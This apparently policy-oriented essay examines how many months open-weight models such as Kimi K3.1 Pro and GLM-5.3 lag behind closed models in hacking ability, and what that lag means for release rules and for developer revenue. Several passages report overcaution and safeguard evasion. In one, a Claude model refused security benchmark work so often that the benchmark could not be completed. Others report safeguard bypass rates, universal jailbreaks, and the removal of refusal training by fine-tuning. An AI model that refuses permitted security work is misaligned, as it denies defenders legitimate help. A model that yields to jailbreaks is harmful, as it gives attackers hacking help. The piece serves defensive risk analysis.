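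Kimi's weights came out on 4 November, 148 days, or just under five months, after the release of Mythos 5 on 9 June. If Mythos Preview was already as good on these networks, the lag counts from 7 April and is 211 days, or about seven months. Unless Mythos Preview is better on them than its successor, an open-weight model had matched it by 4 November. An open-weight model had probably also matched GPT-5.5 by then, which Epoch AI rates well below Mythos Preview at exploiting flaws. On this evidence, Mollick's four to eight months was right for hacking as well as for general ability.

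But the result rests on few runs. On one of the networks, Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, so these runs can't rule out that one model is much better than the other. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) also notes that AISI tested Kimi through an API. A run on the downloaded weights would confirm that the public has the same model.

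On other tests the lag may still be running. GLM-5.3 fell slightly short of Mythos Preview on Anthropic's 100 exploitation tasks. On the Cyber ECI, counting back 6 to 7 months from GLM-5.3's release leads to January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. (Epoch AI's newsletter is less clear. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, wrote on 23 October that the score matched closed models from "6-7 months ago", which could be read as including Mythos Preview.)

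| Threshold | First closed crossing | First open-weight crossing | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5's level on AISI's new networks | 9 June 2026, or 7 April if Mythos Preview was as good | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 4 November 2026 | 148 or 211 days |
| Mythos Preview's success rate on Anthropic's 100 tasks | 7 April 2026 | – | more than 211 days |
| Mythos Preview's score on the Cyber ECI | 7 April 2026 | – | more than 211 days |

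The lower bounds stop at 4 November because Kimi K3.1 Pro might pass both tests. They are based on the assumption that no open-weight model released before then was better at hacking than GLM-5.3.

Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) date the arrival of this capability earlier. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, they wrote for Anthropic in September that models as capable as Mythos Preview "have now arrived". On that view, the delay was 143 days, from 7 April to the release of GLM-5.3's weights on 28 August. A defender who needs to be safe against a model nearly as good as Mythos Preview should plan for a delay of 143 days.

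### What safeguards the release removes

Refusal training is the only one of a closed developer's protections that stays with a model once its weights are downloaded, and fine-tuning can undo it. Z.ai told Reuters that it had protected GLM-5.3 with request screening, monitoring and refusal training. Baptista and Chen report that critics replied that such safeguards are harder to enforce once others can download and alter the model.

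The models' safeguards were weak even before anyone tampered with them. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious requests, but none of the 10 tasks that required it to develop an exploit step by step. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, depending on the technique, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic, which makes Claude, competes with Z.ai and has an interest in that comparison. AISI, which has no such interest, reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro didn't refuse any of the tasks AISI gave it.

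The premise also holds only if closed models are hard to misuse, and some aren't. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, wordings that get past a model's safeguards for almost any request, in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. If attackers can already get hacking help from a closed model, defenders have less time than the lag suggests. But a jailbreak may work for only days or weeks before the developer fixes the model.

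### Who can use the interval, and from when

The number of flaws defenders found is the clearest sign that they used the time. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing, and Fasano and colleagues count more than 10,000 vulnerabilities found in important software. Epoch AI found that the number of serious vulnerabilities in public records from 21 large organisations was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May.

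It is uncertain how much of this was due to the model, since Anthropic had put up as much as $100 million in credits for the search. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that budget. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software that other AI scanners were already searching for bugs, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Whether the model or the money mattered more hardly affects how much time defenders have to prepare. If a large, paid search with any good model finds the flaws, defenders can still run one before attackers have a comparable tool. But the possibility that earlier models would have sufficed weakens the case for keeping the best model from everyone else in the meantime.

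After a flaw is found, someone has to write a fix and users have to install it. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could exploit flaws in Firefox after its developers had fixed them but before the fixes reached users. A published fix can therefore put users at risk until they get it. Fixes take far longer to reach some equipment than they take to reach browsers. A security specialist quoted by SecureWorld singled out cameras, door controls and building systems, which owners often lose track of and rarely update.

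The useful part of the interval is what remains after this work:

spare time = open-weight date − date of access − time to find, fix and install

If two organisations each needed 150 days to find flaws and get fixes installed, one with access to Mythos Preview from 7 April would have finished 61 days before Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out, while one that had to wait for the June models would have finished two days after. Defenders' time should be counted from private access for the people in Project Glasswing. For everyone else it starts later, if at all, because a closed model's safeguards can also block honest security work. The nonprofit SaferAI, for example, couldn't complete its hacking benchmark on Claude Opus 4.7 because the model refused so often.

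Defenders outside the programme may start preparing only when an open-weight model is released. In its case for GLM-5.3, Z.ai argues that small security teams and open-source developers should have strong tools too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. They can both be right about different defenders, since Hugging Face has engineers who can start using a new model during an incident and most hospitals don't.

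On 22 June the leaders of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI models were months away from dramatically speeding up cyber threats. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that infighting in Washington and confusion over how to measure the risk were slowing preparations.

### How much harm a crossing does

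A model that takes over a test network won't necessarily take over a real one. The networks in AISI's July study had no active defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms. Open-weight and closed models faced the same easy network, though, so the measured lag between them may be about right even if both would fail against a well-run company. The networks in the December test were harder. One had antivirus software on every machine and followed basic security guidance, and Kimi K3.1 Pro still got through in some runs.

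Nathan Lambert has been the most persistent critic of the alarm over open weights. His April 2026 Interconnects post, *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, argues, among other objections, that people were assuming a fixed delay and that a lag in general ability needn't apply to hacking. That was a fair criticism at the time, but direct measurements of the hacking lag now exist, and they fall at the short end of the 6 to 18 months Lambert considered a healthy delay.

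An organised criminal group could afford the hardware to run a capable open-weight model privately, though "every teenager", Lambert's comparison, could not. Lambert guessed that Mythos might have 8 trillion parameters and need about 100 data-centre chips, at about $10,000 a day. Open-weight developers have needed much smaller models. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, which is one twenty-fifth of Lambert's guess. At one byte per parameter, it fits on a single large server. AISI estimated that one long run on its July network cost $46 with GLM-5.2, $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and about $85 with the Claude models. Those prices are for rented access, which costs less than private hardware but means a hosting company could notice misuse.

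Lambert's other objections hold up better. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to only a few partners, so strong open models could make it easier for everyone else to assess the danger. Lambert also considers it untenable for the security of essential infrastructure to depend on one private company, and thinks a country that bans open models will lose its influence over them.

In the autumn Lambert went further and wrote that an open-weight Mythos in April would have been more or less fine, because GLM-5.3 had been out for more than a month without much visible harm. But by the time GLM-5.3 came out, defenders had spent almost five months using Mythos Preview to search for flaws. That preparation may be why there was little visible harm in September, so Lambert's observation doesn't show that the preparation was unnecessary.

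Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes a wave of critical vulnerabilities in October that people called "Black October", with emergency teams under strain. Lambert largely stands by the earlier view but is nervous about it and no longer sure that "fine" is the right word. Lambert now predicts a costly period of adjustment for the software industry, in which open models help both attackers and defenders. Lambert also points out that an exploit is only one step in an attack, and that many things have to go right for the attacker before anyone is harmed.

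Security practitioners disagree about whether Mythos is the right threshold. Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, had seen little sign by mid-September that criminals were using AI to discover new flaws, because years-old ones still worked. If so, even a long delay before the best capabilities spread would do little to protect organisations that haven't fixed the old flaws. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, argues that most of the criminal economy isn't limited by any single hard task, so a merely competent agent that runs in private could already help at many stages. By that threshold, defenders' preparation time ended by 16 June 2026, when Z.ai released GLM-5.2.

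Counting the successful attacks that investigators trace to downloaded models, before and after each release, would give better evidence on these disagreements than counting disclosed vulnerabilities. The vulnerability count can't settle them, because defenders may fix a flaw before anyone exploits it. Evidence from attacks will be slow to collect, because developers have no usage records for models that run on attackers' own machines.

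## What the delay means for release rules and for closed developers' revenue

Lags of four to seven months don't by themselves show that rules for closed models are pointless, or that closed developers can't earn back what they spend. People who think the rules are pointless argue that anyone can soon download the same ability. Those who doubt that developers can recover their spending argue that customers will soon have a cheap substitute.

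### Marginal risk depends on the baseline

The marginal risk of a release is the harm it adds to what existing models and other technologies already allow. If attackers can already do something with an older download, another model that helps them do it adds little. The answer depends on the comparison, as in this invented case of a group attempting an attack:

| Tool | Chance of success |
|---|---|
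| No AI | 5% |
| Best existing open-weight model | 10% |
| Closed model, after getting past its safeguards | 14% |
| New open-weight model, safeguards removed | 15% |

The new release adds 10, 5 or 1 percentage points. The 1-point figure is fair only if the group could get past the closed model's safeguards and keep doing so.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) recommends comparing a new model with both existing tools and closed models. It also recommends that developers tamper with their own model before release to find out what a skilled user could get from it. Concordia AI produced the framework with Z.ai, which publishes open-weight models.

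### How small additions become a large one

Suppose a regulator allows any release that adds at most one percentage point to the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack. The chance starts at 2%, developers publish four models a year, and each adds 0.8 points. Every release passes, but after three years the chance is 2 + 12 × 0.8 = 11.6%. The rule fails because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Bengio and colleagues warn of this effect, and Tse and colleagues want developers to periodically review whether the accumulated trend calls for a different threshold.

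Using the closed frontier as the baseline makes the problem worse. An open-weight model that is always five months behind never exceeds the frontier, so by that measure it adds no risk, however dangerous both models have become. Tse and colleagues would scale their checks roughly this way, with the lightest checks for models well below the closed frontier. But they also set "red lines", outcomes so harmful that a model that crosses one shouldn't be released at all.

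A limit on total risk works similarly. In the example, a 5% limit would block the fourth release. That may seem unfair to the fourth developer, whose model adds no more risk than each of the other three, and the limit doesn't bind developers in other countries.

### Whether rules for closed models still matter

In a joint investigation published on 20 November, the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China reject the assumption that Chinese models "remain safely six months behind the American frontier" in cybersecurity. They consider Z.ai's GLM-5.3 comparable to Mythos Preview after only five months, and add that stripping its safeguards costs a few thousand dollars in computing. If they are right, a rule that keeps attackers away from a closed model delays them by five months.

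Five months is hardly different from six, though, and the same Z.ai model is 6 to 7 months behind on the Cyber ECI. How dangerous the models are on release has changed more than the delay has. The chairs also cite break-ins at South Korean banks in September and October, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. The break-ins are a reason to worry about such models, but they are evidence against controls on closed models only if the attacker needed an ability that closed developers had recently been restricting.

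If the yearly harm from freely available models would otherwise grow by 12 units each year, keeping them five months behind closed models makes it 5 units lower in every year that the lag lasts. A two-month lag would make it 2 units lower. As long as attackers can't use the closed models during the lag, the value of controls on those models is proportional to the lag and disappears only when the lag reaches zero. If attackers can use a closed model from its first day, the lag gives no protection.

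The benefit also depends on what people do with the time. Tse and colleagues judge a release partly by how much harm society can absorb, so the same weights could be too dangerous to release in April but acceptable by October. Five months is enough to fix many software flaws but probably too short to set up some of the other defences that Bengio and colleagues list, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA or stockpiling vaccines. Bengio and colleagues also find little evidence on how well such measures work against harms from AI.

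Waiting also keeps the choice open, since nobody can undo an open-weight release. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that OpenAI could withdraw an April 2025 update of GPT-4o that encouraged self-harm, but couldn't withdraw the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which has more than 3 million downloads a month.

Rules for closed models might lengthen the lag. The House chairs write that Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models and copy their abilities. If this copying, known as distillation, explains much of the catching up, stricter customer checks should lengthen the lag for thresholds that closed models cross after the checks tighten. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Nathan Lambert accepts that distillation helps Chinese companies but expects that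 restricting it won't be decisive.

### Rules for the open-weight developers themselves

Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones. Developers can publish green models in full, should release yellow ones in stages or to approved users, and should hold back red ones. The threshold for treating an ability as dangerous should be lower for open-weight models than for closed ones, because developers can't monitor or restrict how people use open-weight models. They cite the two-week delay of GLM-5.3's weights as a good example of staged release, although Z.ai is judging its own conduct here.

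Developers can also keep dangerous material out of the training data. Bengio and colleagues report that this can resist hostile fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training. Casper and colleagues are more cautious. Filtering has greatly reduced what some models know about biological weapons risks, but one attempt with gpt-oss didn't work, and it is unclear whether filtering suits hacking, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. If filtering works, a developer could use it to lengthen the lag in one dangerous skill with little effect on a general score such as the ECI.

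Lambert thinks outright bans on open models are impossible to implement. Training a model near the frontier costs little compared with running one for many customers, so if the US banned open models, another country would publish them, and they would reach American users with less oversight.

The House chairs' proposal is narrower. They want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and they want a national effort to build American models that companies can download (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*). That would reduce dependence on China but not misuse, because attackers can remove an American model's safeguards too. If the American models were better than the Chinese ones, the lag would shrink.

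Most leading open-weight developers are Chinese, so Beijing's rules may matter more than Washington's. On 16 October China proposed adding 40 technologies to its export control list, 23 of them in AI. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data and of agents that serve defence or core government work. EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) reports that the draft treats giving foreigners access to a service differently from transferring the technology behind it.

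AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft exempts technology that is already public and offers simplified licensing for open-source exports. The exemption protects models that people can already download, but a new model isn't public until its developer publishes it, so the government could still gain a say over the next release. There is little sign of a slowdown so far. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, after some transfers began requiring advance registration on 16 October.

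### How fast a model's revenue fades

*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) reconstructed weekly sales of 358 model versions on OpenRouter from February 2024 to October 2026. After a four-week launch period, the median version among those in the top tenth for ability at launch lost half its share of revenue within 12 weeks and 96% within a year. Newer versions from other developers, open-weight and closed together, took about four fifths of the lost share. Price cuts explained almost none of the loss.

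These figures are shares of total revenue on the site, which grew about twelvefold during a typical version's first year. The median version still on sale after a year therefore earned only 8% less in dollars.

To explain the decline, Zhang and colleagues model how buyers choose. Leaving out other features, such as speed, a version's share is proportional to

exp(*θ* × ability − *λ* × ln price)

Ability is in standard deviations across models, and *θ* and *λ* measure how strongly buyers respond to ability and price. The estimate of *θ* is 2.74, so one extra standard deviation of ability multiplies a version's share about 15 times relative to the alternatives. A version's ability is fixed, while the frontier rises by about 1.03 standard deviations a year. With a typical share of 1.6%, a version should lose share at a yearly rate of

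2.74 × (1 − 0.016) × 1.03 = 2.78

After a year it keeps exp(−2.78), or 6%, of its original share. The predicted rate is 8% faster than the one they measured directly.

### What a smaller gap should do to closed developers

Between early 2024 and spring 2026, the gap between the frontier and the best open-weight model fell from 0.76 to 0.39 standard deviations. At the frontier's average pace of improvement, those gaps equal about nine months and four and a half months. The later figure is within Epoch AI's estimate of four to six months.

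Zhang and colleagues then calculate what the narrowing, which they round to 0.36, does to closed developers. Their model has an "outside option", meaning whatever buyers use instead of the paid versions in the comparison. They treat the narrowing as an improvement in that option:

- its appeal rises by a factor of exp(2.74 × 0.36) = 2.68
- its share of use rises from 19% to 0.19 × 2.68 / (0.81 + 0.19 × 2.68) = 39%
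- the yearly rate at which it takes share from a closed developer rises from 0.53 to 1.09

If every closed developer stopped improving, each would lose 41% of its share in a year at the lower rate and 66% at the higher one.

This doubling is calculated rather than observed in the sales data. The 19% comes from the last quarter of the period, when the gap had already narrowed. The result is therefore better read as a forecast of what would happen if the gap narrowed by the same amount again, which would almost close it. The outside option is also a poor stand-in for open-weight models. It consists of free services, little-used models and models without matching test data, while paid open-weight models are among the versions being compared. Its measured share actually fell, from 27% before May 2025 to 15% afterwards.

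But OpenRouter's figures leave out companies that run downloaded models themselves. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on American servers to help with about 80,000 exchanges a day between guests and hosts. DoorDash has approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Both companies told House investigators that they had paid the Chinese developers nothing. Closed developers may be losing this business without the loss appearing in market data.

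### Who still pays for the frontier

Many customers keep paying for closed models when cheaper ones are available. Anthropic had the highest revenue of any developer on OpenRouter in 106 of 116 weeks, although buyers there can switch to a cheaper model by changing one line of text. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that Anthropic has added more than $65 billion in annualised revenue since it released its coding agent, Claude Code, in May 2025. They also report that Fireworks, a company that hosts open-weight models, handles more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice what OpenAI's API handled at the end of March. Open-weight models can therefore account for a large share of use while closed models keep most of the revenue.

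Whether that can last depends on how sensitive buyers are to price. An open-weight model might be 0.39 standard deviations behind a closed one and cost a tenth as much. With the lowest estimate of *λ*, 0.69, the formula predicts that it would get 1.7 times the closed model's tokens but only 17% of its revenue. With 1.87, which Zhang and colleagues infer from profit margins, it would get 25 times the tokens and two and a half times the revenue. They have no price experiment to show which estimate is right. Anthropic's long lead fits the lower value better, but brand and software could also explain it.

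Sensitivity to ability also differs by task, so a short lag costs closed developers the most revenue where last year's ability is good enough. In programming, which makes up half of the classified traffic, *θ* is about 3.0, and a leading version loses half its share in nine weeks. For trivia *θ* is about 0.5, and in translation leading versions didn't lose share with age. Lambert likewise expects open models to spread in repetitive automated work and closed ones to keep workers who bring a new problem every hour. Airbnb's other use of Qwen, summarising about 250,000 support cases and calls a day, is repetitive work.

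A new frontier model's revenue depends less on the open-weight lag than on how quickly rivals release new models. The median version loses three quarters of its revenue share within five and a half months of launch. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a frontier version needs annualised revenue of roughly $0.3 billion to $3 billion within a month of launch to repay its own training run. Developers can survive these short product lives because they reuse the data and methods behind one version in the next. A developer's lead in ability shrinks by only 40% to 50% a year.

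### If the supply of open releases changes

Every lag so far depended on someone choosing to publish, and none shows how far behind the slower publishers are. By Raschka's count, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out, while Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind. If the Chinese developers had stopped publishing this autumn, the lag could have nearly tripled even if closed developers had changed nothing.

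Lambert expects the Chinese open-weight companies to run into funding trouble first, "as soon as later this year", with effects on their models 3 to 9 months later. If money runs short in December 2026, weaker models would appear between March and September 2027, so the short lags of autumn 2026 can't refute the forecast.

State support could postpone financial trouble for Chinese developers of open models. The House chairs write that leading Chinese developers are covering heavy losses with help from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing. This support also makes the supply of open models depend on the Chinese government, which has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced ones. Some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Such terms may send paying customers back to closed models,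 but they won't prevent criminals who have the model weights from using them.

If Chinese developers released fewer open models, other publishers could fill part of the gap. Lambert expects American open models to regain ground slowly from early 2027, and thinks governments and companies that don't want to depend on a few suppliers will find new ways to fund them. A Chinese retreat might therefore lengthen the lag without stopping open models from eventually matching closed ones' capabilities. Controls on closed models would work for longer, and their developers could keep charging for capabilities that open models didn't yet have.

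An average that counts only completed lags would be slow to show any of this. The way developers launch models is an earlier sign. If they routinely launch models without a release date for the weights, as with GLM-5.4, a rule or revenue plan based on a five-month lag will need revising before the average changes.
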